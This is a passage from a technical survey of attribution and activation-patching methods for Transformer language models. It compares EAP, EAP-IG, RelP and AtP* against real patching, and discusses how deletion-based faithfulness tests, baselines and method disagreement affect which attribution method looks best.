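These results concern rankings. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimated effects are to the true ones, so AtP\* has no correlation to compare with those of later methods. They do offer a safeguard that few attribution methods have. A user can patch random subsets of the components that AtP\* ranks low to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect it missed.

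### Connections between components

A circuit is a small part of the model that reproduces a behavior by itself, and finding one means scoring connections as well as components. Since each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, one can replace the output of component u as it reaches component v and leave it unchanged everywhere else. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 such connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each as

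(zᵤ(x′) − zᵤ(x)) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ is the output of u.

EAP fails whenever the gradient on the clean prompt is zero, which is always the case for some choices of L. One common example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the patched model's predictions and the original ones. Before any patching the two are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, and every connection gets a score of zero.

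Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG applies Integrated Gradients (IG) to this problem. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, averages the gradients over the blends, and multiplies the average by the same difference in activations. If the lead in the earlier example moved evenly from −2 to 6, five steps would give an estimate of −0.78, compared with −0.020 from the clean gradient alone. But EAP-IG changes the whole prompt along the path, while patching changes one connection and keeps the rest clean, so more steps may not bring the score closer to the patching effect.

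On six tasks with GPT-2 small, including IOI and subject–verb agreement, EAP-IG's scores correlated with real patching effects at above 0.8, always more strongly than EAP's. But the typical error in a score was hardly smaller than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all connections agreed better with the ranking from patching. EAP-IG was better mainly among the 50 or so most important connections.

Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuits themselves. They kept the selected connections clean, corrupted all the others, and calculated

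circuit faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, and b and b′ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. On IOI, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit that scores 2.29 has a faithfulness of 0.6. EAP and EAP-IG both leveled off at about this value, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG was far ahead of EAP on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had missed the connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block, without which the rest of the circuit is nearly useless. For the same reason, a circuit can include most of the right components and still fail. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90 percent of the components in a manually discovered IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

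Averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, is much simpler than EAP-IG and matched or beat it on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using gradients from both ends of the path.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight path is itself a problem. For one connection on IOI, they found that the gradient stayed near zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, bends the path to avoid such flat stretches. At each step it moves the current activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt. These are the results on GPT-2 small with 97.5 percent of connections removed:

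| Method | Circuit faithfulness, IOI | Circuit faithfulness, Greater-Than | Time for IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 s |

In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. The largest gain over EAP-IG that Zhang and colleagues report is 17.7 percentage points, on IOI. There is little room for improvement on tasks where EAP-IG already does well.

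Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. A flat stretch of the path doesn't affect an exact integral, because the output doesn't change there. It matters only when a few steps have to represent the whole path. EAP-GP also gives up completeness, because it multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference in activations, as one does for a straight line, although its path is bent. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits and their overlap with manually found ones, so it is unknown whether EAP-GP's individual scores agree better with real patching.

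### LRP coefficients in place of gradients

The edits to the backward pass that improve token attributions can also improve patching estimates. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficient from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). In practice, it freezes the normalization denominators and the gates inside the activation functions, and halves the gradient at the products in gated layers. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

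Freezing a gate can predict the effect of a large change better than using the true slope. At an input of 3, SiLU outputs 2.86 and has a slope of 1.09. If patching sets the input to 0, the output falls by 2.86, but the slope predicts a fall of 3.26. With the gate frozen at 0.953, the predicted fall is 3 × 0.953 = 2.86. This prediction is exact because the replacement is zero, but it is an approximation for other replacements.

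Freezing the normalization denominator can make individual scores worse, as the errors of direct logit attribution on GPT-2 small showed. Kramár and colleagues use a model that only divides a vector by its length to work out when freezing helps. If patching turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the frozen version predicts the output exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1). If patching changes the vector only slightly, the ordinary gradient is usually more accurate. Freezing should therefore help most when the patch replaces a whole residual stream, and may hurt when it changes one small component.

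Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. The table lists the correlations from the smallest model to the largest, with attribution patching first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
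| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP is better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. The weakest results are on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. The smaller model from the same family reaches at least 0.92 everywhere with the same rules, so size may explain the poor results, but one large model is not enough to tell.

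Jafari and colleagues applied the rules together, so the correlations do not show which one matters most. The rule for activation functions is a likely candidate, since removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small had not made attribution patching more accurate. RelP also leaves the softmax derivative unchanged, so it would still give −0.020 for the key in the saturated example. The experiment did not cover queries and keys, where AtP\* found most of the missed attention components.

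RelP also found finer-grained circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those IG found with 10 steps, using a fraction of the computation. The circuits' units were features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active, more interpretable units.

### Errors from the rest of the network

The softmax correction in AtP\* assumes that the error arises right after the patched activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that this is often wrong. They expand the effect of a patch δ one term further:

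I(n) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the activation. The second term depends on the whole network downstream. For feed-forward neurons in three model families, this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. This doesn't contradict the success of AtP\* on queries and keys, because they feed straight into a softmax, where the local curvature can be the main source of error.

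Zhang and Wang divide the second term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 or above suggests that the estimate may be unreliable. In the earlier example, the score is 0.06 for the small patch and about 4 for the large one, so it correctly flags the large-patch estimate. They also add the term to the first-order estimate to correct it. For the large patch, a single correction moves the estimate only from −0.020 to −0.098, but splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives −0.92, about 5 percent from the true value. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced error by up to 82 percent.

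The computation required limits the correction's usefulness. Each correction takes one forward and two backward passes, and the second backward pass is specific to one component, whereas actually patching that component takes a single forward pass. Unless a user needs something that patching cannot provide, it seems simpler to patch the suspicious components directly, as Kramár and colleagues do.

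### How gradient estimates rank in benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares circuit-finding methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution and mask optimization located circuits best. Mask optimization trains a set of switches to learn which components the model can do without. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the two best attribution methods in the benchmark were EAP with corrupted prompts as the replacement and EAP-IG with blended inputs. Gradient estimates are therefore among the best tools available for locating circuits, at least for the units the benchmark uses, which are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

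A method can rank highly even if some of its scores are inaccurate. The benchmark measures whether the selected circuits behave like the full model across a range of sizes, and getting a few vital connections right can be enough to do well. Results from a follow-up competition suggest that individual scores are noisy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

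The best estimate may also depend on the component's depth. Edin and colleagues tested GIM, their set of edits to the backward pass, on internal representations in Llama-3.2 1B. In each layer, they replaced the highest- or lowest-scored representations with the layer's average and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In early layers, GIM did much better than IG, attribution patching and the softmax correction from AtP\*, but IG was slightly ahead in middle and late layers. Other models and datasets showed similar patterns.

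This may be because the gradient for an early layer has passed through many softmaxes, products and normalizations, which leaves GIM more distortions to correct. Gradients for layers near the output have passed through few of these operations, so the exactness of IG matters more there. Edin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their measure also removes many representations at once, so it does not show which method best predicts the effect of patching a single representation.

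### What patching itself measures

One can replace a key and measure the effect instead of deciding in advance whether the key deserves credit for routing information. But the measured effect depends on the replacement. Jafari and colleagues swap the two names in an IOI prompt, which reverses the right answer, while Hanna and colleagues introduce a third name, which only removes the basis for choosing between the original two. The same head can have a different effect in each case, so correlations from the two studies are not directly comparable.

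Patching also cannot detect the importance of activations that are the same on both prompts. A head that detects someone giving something away may be essential to the IOI task, but if its activation doesn't differ between the prompts, patching it changes nothing. The gradient estimate is also zero, because it is proportional to the difference in activations, so both methods misleadingly suggest that the head is unimportant. Kramár and colleagues note that queries can appear unimportant for this reason. Replacing the activation with zero would avoid this problem, but it can push the model into states that it never reaches on real text, where the model may fail even if the component is unimportant.

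Later components can also compensate for a patched one. Edin and colleagues list several ways that earlier researchers had seen this happen. Some attention heads and neurons suppress the signal from earlier layers, and suppress it less when that signal weakens. Normalization rescales the remaining signal. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and a backup head adds 1.5 only once the first head's output has dropped by half. Replacing the first head's output with zero lowers the logit by 0.5, but the gradient on the clean prompt, where the backup is inactive, predicts a drop of 2.

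In this example, the gradient estimate is 2, four times the patching result of 0.5. But 2 is what the head contributed to the original output, so under the firing-squad principle that Edin and colleagues defend, it is the better attribution, and a method that agreed more closely with patching would be less faithful. The patching result of 0.5 is the value needed to predict the effect of disabling the head.

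One could try to avoid compensation by measuring only a component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the final logits while all later components stay fixed. Kramár and colleagues point out that this is easy to compute exactly for every component. However, it leaves out any influence that passes through later components, so it is zero for every component at an earlier token, such as a head at the second "Tom" that marks the name as repeated.

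## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

Most tests of faithfulness remove tokens and measure how the model's output changes, but the ranking of attribution methods can depend on how the tokens are removed.

You et al. ran two such tests on BERT, using one classifier for single sentences from film reviews (SST) and another for longer reviews (IMDB). The first test removes one token at a time, as in leave-one-out (LOO), and correlates the changes in the predicted class's logit with the attribution scores. The second removes tokens cumulatively, once starting from the lowest score and once from the highest. The deletion gap is the average logit in the first run minus the average in the second. It is large when removing low-scored tokens lowers the logit much less than removing high-scored ones.

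| Method | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP's agreement with leave-one-out (LOO) is more than twice AttnLRP's, but AttnLRP has the larger deletion gap. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on both tests, though its lead in LOO agreement is only 0.01.

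The difference of 0.04 in the SST gap is probably too small to mean much. You et al. also tried freezing the attention weights in only some of BERT's 12 layers. Freezing them in every layer except the first gave a gap of 0.98. Freezing the first layer too lowered the gap to 0.79, while the correlation stayed at 0.52. Freezing that one layer therefore changed the gap by almost five times the difference between the two methods. The correlation result is firmer. Correlation rose from 0.22 with only the last layer frozen to 0.55 with the last six frozen. The two tests disagreed on IMDB, where freezing the last two layers raised the gap from 6.36 to 6.67 but lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

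### Why leave-one-out does badly on a deletion test

LOO measures the effect of each single removal exactly, but both LRP variants have larger deletion gaps, more than twice as large on IMDB. The deletion test removes many tokens together (in blocks of 16 on IMDB), and single removals miss redundant tokens.

A toy model from Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, shows how much this can matter:

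f(x) = 0.7 · (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ or x₄)

Each "or" equals 1 if at least one of its two features is present. With all four features present, the output is 1, and removing any single feature leaves it at 1. LOO therefore gives every feature a score of zero and can't rank them, but comprehensiveness depends on the ranking. Removing the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ lowers the output by a cumulative 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which averages 0.6, the best possible comprehensiveness. The order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ gives 0, 0, 0.3 and 1, which averages 0.325, the worst possible. Breaking LOO's tie at random gives about 0.42 on average.

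Because the two tests reward different treatments of redundancy, some disagreement between them would remain even with perfect measurements.

### Why Integrated Gradients looks so bad here

Redundancy can't explain the results for Integrated Gradients (IG). Its deletion gap on IMDB is negative, which means removing the tokens IG scored highest hurt the prediction less than removing the ones it scored lowest.

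In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found the opposite, also with BERT on IMDB. They masked 10 to 90 percent of the tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. Masking IG's top tokens lowered the probability by 0.350, and masking its bottom tokens lowered it by only 0.026, the second-best result among 16 methods. On SST-2, masking IG's top tokens lowered the probability by 0.401, close to the best method's 0.427.

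One possible reason is IG's baseline, which You and colleagues don't state for their text experiments. In Enguehard's tests, changing the baseline reversed the ranking of IG and Discretized IG.

The form of removal differs too. You et al. block all attention to the removed token, so the other tokens receive the attention it used to get. IG instead estimates the effect of replacing the token's embedding with a baseline vector, which stays in the sequence and still attracts attention. *Normalized AOPC* avoids this mismatch by using the mask token both as IG's baseline and as the replacement in the test, except on GPT-2, which has no mask token.

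Correlation with LOO is also a harsh measure for IG. It compares the sizes of all the scores, whereas a deletion test uses only their order. IG moves all the tokens at once, so even exact IG scores need not resemble the effects of removing single tokens. Dividing the scores by their sum, as in the test on digits, can reverse all the signs for some texts but not others, and the correlations could then average out near zero.

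No study has varied these choices one at a time. The baseline seems the most likely cause of the negative gap, because the deletion gap is itself a ranking test and the LRP methods did well when tokens were removed in the same way. The correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 are therefore evidence about one implementation of IG, and only weak evidence about the method in general.

### The replacement can decide the winner

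Every deletion test has to replace what it removes with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues proved in *Back to the Baseline* (2024) that the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model.

For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), replacing x₁ with zero changes the output by 3 and replacing x₂ with zero changes it by 5, so the best ranking under this test puts x₂ first. Gradient × input, IG from a zero baseline, and methods that blank out parts of the input all give this ranking. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the chosen feature, the average change is 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the best ranking puts x₁ first, as the gradient alone does. Both rankings are right about the model, the first for the effect of removing a feature and the second for the effect of adding noise to it.

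Deep networks show the same sensitivity. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement. Rankings on a vision Transformer were similarly unstable. They didn't test text, but the argument applies there too. If a test replaces words with mask tokens, IG from a mask baseline has an advantage over gradient × input, whose implicit baseline is zero. Using the same replacement for the attribution and the test makes sense when the user wants to know about that replacement, but less sense for deciding which method is more faithful in general.

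A better replacement would remove the information without making the input strange to the model, but Picard and colleagues found no existing one that did. They measured strangeness as the distance from an image to the nearest familiar image in the network's internal features. The replacements that lowered the logits most also moved images furthest from familiar ones.

This trade-off also undermines the insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scored pixels first. Insertion looks more reliable because its rankings changed much less with the replacement, but 80 percent of its score came from images far outside the training distribution. It may partly reward whichever method makes the image look normal again soonest.

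### Scores from different models are not on the same scale

Deletion scores also depend on the model in ways that have nothing to do with the attribution. *Normalized AOPC* shows this with two linear models, for which the correct attributions are known:

f₁(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂(x) = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With every feature equal to 1, both models output 1, and each feature's contribution is its weight. Removing features in the correct order gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for f₁ and 0.90 for f₂. The attribution is perfect in both cases, but f₂ scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature.

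Real language models differ more than this. On one dataset, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues count 11 studies at leading conferences that compared such scores between models. Their remedy rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any removal order could reach on that input:

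normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the limits exactly means trying all N! orders of N tokens, which was done only for texts of up to 12 tokens. For longer texts, beam search builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. Rescaling the scores sometimes substantially changed the ranking of models by faithfulness.

Rescaling applies the same formula to both methods, so which of the two scores better on a single input stays the same, but their averages over many inputs can change because rescaling gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range.

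Different limits could also partly explain why IG's FEVER scores vary widely across language models. But a low limit doesn't explain IG's score of 0.03 on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, since AttnLRP scored 0.61 with the same model and data.

### Comparing attributions with random tokens

A raw deletion score also doesn't show whether an attribution is better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the top-scored 20 percent of tokens with random sets of the same size. They measure how much of the prediction survives when the model sees only the chosen tokens r:

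retention = (s(r) − s(empty)) / (s(x) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the score is 0.78 for the whole text, 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" and 0.50 for an empty text, so the retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution's tokens beat. In the example it is 92 percent, and 50 percent would be chance.

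The second version of the test fills the empty places with words from other texts in the dataset, after excluding words that give away the label. This keeps the text at its normal length. In the example, retention drops to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 percent.

Basu and Chakraborty ran both versions on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. They scored tokens by attention weights and by gradients. The table gives some of the win rates for attention. The task in e-SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

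| Model and dataset | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

With Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the choice between deletion and replacement also reverses the order of the methods. The gradient's win rate is about 83 percent either way, while attention does slightly better than the gradient with deletion and far worse with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on the intervention. Their results support this, but the extreme cases are not typical. With 55 percent as the threshold for positive evidence, 23 of the 28 verdicts on attention were the same for deletion and replacement.

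Gradients look worse in the comparison with chance. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50 percent. Of these, 14 used the gradient, which is half of its 28 combinations. In several of the worst examples, the gradient gave its top score to the word "a" in a sentence full of praise. These results are for a basic gradient score, and Basu and Chakraborty left IG out for the larger models because it needed too much memory.

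IG had mixed results on BERT. Its retention was the second highest of four methods on SST-2 (0.492) and the lowest on IMDB (0.149). Its reported rate of significant wins over random tokens was 0 percent on both datasets, but the test may have missed some. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts, about 50 of them must have that p-value before any counts as significant. A true rate of several percent would then appear as zero.

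Some replacements make the test meaningless. GPT-2 never encountered mask tokens in training, and when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with an "unknown word" token, attention's win rate on SST-2 fell from 59.8 to 12.9 percent. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved attention's win rate with GPT-2 on SST-2 from 72.7 to 43.4 percent. However, GPT-2 labeled only 52 to 74 percent of these sentences correctly, so there may have been little sensible behavior to explain.

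### A test with known answers

Another approach uses a task where the right evidence is known in advance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use subject–verb agreement. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the model has to give "smile" a higher logit than "smiles", and the attribution should point to "officers". They built a set of 29,000 natural sentences and attributed the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

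The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens, counting only sentences that the model got right. ALTI-Logit takes what each attention block adds to the final vector and traces it back to the input tokens, with the attention weights frozen.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
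| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient (unsigned) | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP does best on Llama and ties for the lead on BERT, but on GPT-2 it falls behind both ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. The larger model from each family shows the same pattern, except that AttnLRP leads outright on BERT-large. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the three architectures share most of their components. Gradient × input does no better than chance on GPT-2 small. On BERT, AttnLRP beats CP-LRP in this test, even though CP-LRP correlated much better with LOO.

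The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. One alternative counts a token as correct if its attribution is positive inside the subject or zero or negative outside it. Gradient × input then ranks first on all six models, but its scores of about 0.5 to 0.6 are close to chance. The unsigned gradient scores 0.04 on BERT because its attributions are never negative, so nearly every token outside the subject counts as an error. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is based on the wrong assumption that a good attribution must change sign at the edge of the subject.

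These known answers come from grammar, but the model may have used other evidence. In the example, "love" is also plural, so a model could get "smile" right by copying the form of the earlier verb. A faithful attribution would then highlight "love" and lose points. Tests that plant the decisive word in the training data make the correct answer more certain, but they use less natural text. An earlier version of this benchmark also mislabeled some answers because it always chose the first subject in the sentence, even when that subject belonged to another verb. Correcting this raised one of ALTI-Logit's scores on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

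Arras and colleagues left out IG because it needs a baseline, and a user who doesn't know the right answer has no way to choose one.

### Training models on the interventions

If the problem is that models have never seen inputs with missing words, one solution is to train them on such inputs. Hesse and colleagues did this for images by fine-tuning each network on pictures with missing patches. Basu and Chakraborty object that fine-tuning changes the model, so the test results no longer apply to the model people use.

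Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this objection by building the intervention into training from the start. They call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within some tolerance, and the model was trained on the kind of altered input those interventions produce.

Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in words hidden behind a mask token. The share of hidden words varies randomly from none to all, so training covers every stage of a deletion test. The model also learns to treat a mask token as an unknown word, and Madsen and colleagues use that token as the baseline for IG. The model scores within about 10 percent of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the loss in ability appears modest.

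This makes the test fairer, but it doesn't show that the token scores pass it. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the change in a logit when the mask replaces one token, which is a form of LOO. They then compute IG, which can give very different scores when tokens interact. Their interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, and none measures whether the IG scores predict the effect of masking a word. Training used only whole words and whole masks, not the blends of the two along IG's path, although they describe that path as running through states the model trained on. Masking one word at a time would fit their definition better. The approach also doesn't help with existing models, most of which never trained on masks.

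### Can one number per token be right?

All these tests assume that a good list of token scores exists. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, question this. Many users read a token's score as the amount by which the output would fall without it, and for that to hold in every text, the model would have to be additive:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + Σᵢ w(tᵢ)

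where w(tᵢ) is a fixed weight for each token. They prove that a Transformer with one layer and no position vectors can't compute such a function, apart from trivial cases.

The proof uses a text that repeats a single token. Every copy has the same value vector, and the attention weights sum to one, so the head outputs that same vector whether the text contains one copy or ten. The rest of the model therefore receives the same input and gives the same output. An additive model would add w for every copy, so the two models can agree only if w is zero.

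Leemann and colleagues therefore propose two scores per token, a value v and an importance s, in a model they call SLALOM:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = Σᵢ aᵢ v(tᵢ), where aᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

Suppose "superb" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "thin" has a value of −2 and an importance of 1. The output is then 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 × 2 = 1.66. Removing "superb" lowers the output by 3.66, and removing "thin" raises it by 1.34. The corresponding scores, 3.66 and −1.34, add up to 2.31 instead of 1.66. Adding a neutral word with a value of 0 and an importance of 1 lowers the output to 1.30 because it takes attention away from "superb", so a single negative score would make the neutral word look like criticism.

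Defenders of attribution reply that the theorem covers all texts at once, whereas an attribution explains only one. They add that the gradient accurately describes how any smooth model responds to small changes in a single input, though removing a word is not a small change.

The theorem's conditions are also narrower than they look. BERT normally places a special token at the start of every text, which rules out the texts in the proof. If that token has a value of zero and all tokens get equal attention, the head can output both Σw/(1 + n) and n/(1 + n) for a text of n words. A later layer can then recover Σw by dividing the first number by one minus the second. A Transformer with a fixed first token can therefore be additive in principle, but trained ones don't seem to be. When Leemann and colleagues gave BERT two texts joined together, the log-odds for the joined text did not equal the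 sum of the log-odds for the separate texts. They also report that the mismatch persists in practical models with position vectors.

The best reply is that attribution scores need not predict the effect of removing tokens. IG and the Shapley value divide a total among the tokens by a stated rule, which is possible however strongly the tokens interact. But this defense means giving up deletion tests and LOO as ways to evaluate the scores, because they measure a property the scores were not designed to have.

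A user who does want predictions can test them directly. Leemann and colleagues alter texts and measure how closely the outputs an explanation predicts match the model's real outputs. This test needs no ranking, and it works whether an explanation gives one score per token, two scores per token, or scores for groups of words. Someone still has to choose how to alter the texts.

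## Agreement across methods, inputs and retrained models

Attribution methods agree far less with one another on a Transformer than on a simple recurrent network. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, trained a one-layer LSTM and DistilBERT on five English datasets. They ranked the tokens of 500 texts from each dataset using Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT, LIME and two approximations of SHAP, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

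τ = (token pairs in the same order − token pairs in the opposite order) / all token pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. Excluding comparisons between closely related methods, τ averaged 0.43 on the LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. On average, two methods therefore put about 71 percent of token pairs in the same order on the LSTM but only 55 percent on DistilBERT, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The table gives some of the results for IG.

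| IG compared with | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, DistilBERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Agreement between these methods and attention was low on both models (0.18 on the LSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT).

The methods may agree closely on the LSTM only because the model is simple. On a linear function, IG, DeepLIFT and SHAP give identical scores if they share a baseline. Agreement on the LSTM also fell when the task required comparing two sentences instead of judging one. Experiments on tabular data in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also suggest that disagreement grows with model complexity. DistilBERT differs from the LSTM in depth, size and pre-training, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the Transformer's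 layers.

Some of the disagreement on DistilBERT is probably numerical. Grad-SHAP averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input, so it estimates nearly the same quantity as IG. The τ between the two methods was close to 1 on the LSTM but only about 0.5 on DistilBERT, which suggests that the gradient varies too much along the path for a few samples to estimate the average accurately. Neely and colleagues also used padding as the baseline, and IG did badly with that baseline in Enguehard's tests.

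### What a low correlation means

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights are poor explanations partly because they correlate weakly with gradient × input and leave-one-out (LOO). Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as a test. If there were one ideal ranking, at most one of several weakly correlated methods could be close to it, but the correlation would not show which. They also doubt that a single ideal exists. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behavior, so several different rankings could be equally faithful. Integrated gradients and LOO, for instance, treat redundant words differently because they measure different things.

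A low τ can also come from disagreement over the order of unimportant words. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a review sentence with an average τ of 0.01, even though the heat maps look similar and nearly every method highlights "technically". Suppose two methods both rank "superb" first and "thin" second in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", but put the other seven words in opposite orders. Then 15 of the 36 pairs agree and 21 disagree, so τ is −0.17, although a reader would draw the same conclusion from both. Comparing only the top few words avoids this problem, but requires choosing how many to compare, and Neely and colleagues note that other researchers still found widespread disagreement using this approach.

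In 2022 they advised trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition, alongside diagnostic tests. The human check selects for plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against judging faithfulness by plausibility.

### Bias toward certain words and positions

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for systematic causes of disagreement by training models on a task with nothing to learn. They assigned random labels to random sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas, and trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, with ten random seeds each. As expected, both classified at about chance level. For six attribution methods, the researchers recorded which token got the top score in each of 1,000 test sequences.

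An unbiased method would place its top token equally often in every position and on every type of token. Kamp and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance from this even distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The table shows the average distance over the six methods.

| Tokens in the sequences | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Word bias, BERT | Word bias, ModernBERT |
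|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and periods | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Periods and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Distinct punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT generally had less position bias but more word bias. The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Its position bias reached 0.66 on ModernBERT with periods and commas, mostly because the first token often got the top score. Integrated Gradients had a position bias of 0.16 there, but it favored periods over commas.

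Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias to the methods, because the data contain no signal and the methods disagree about the same model. However, random labels rule out only the data as the source of the bias. A classifier that performs at chance still computes some function of its input, and that function could respond most to the first token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, so even the top token made little difference to the output, and the methods were ranking very small effects.

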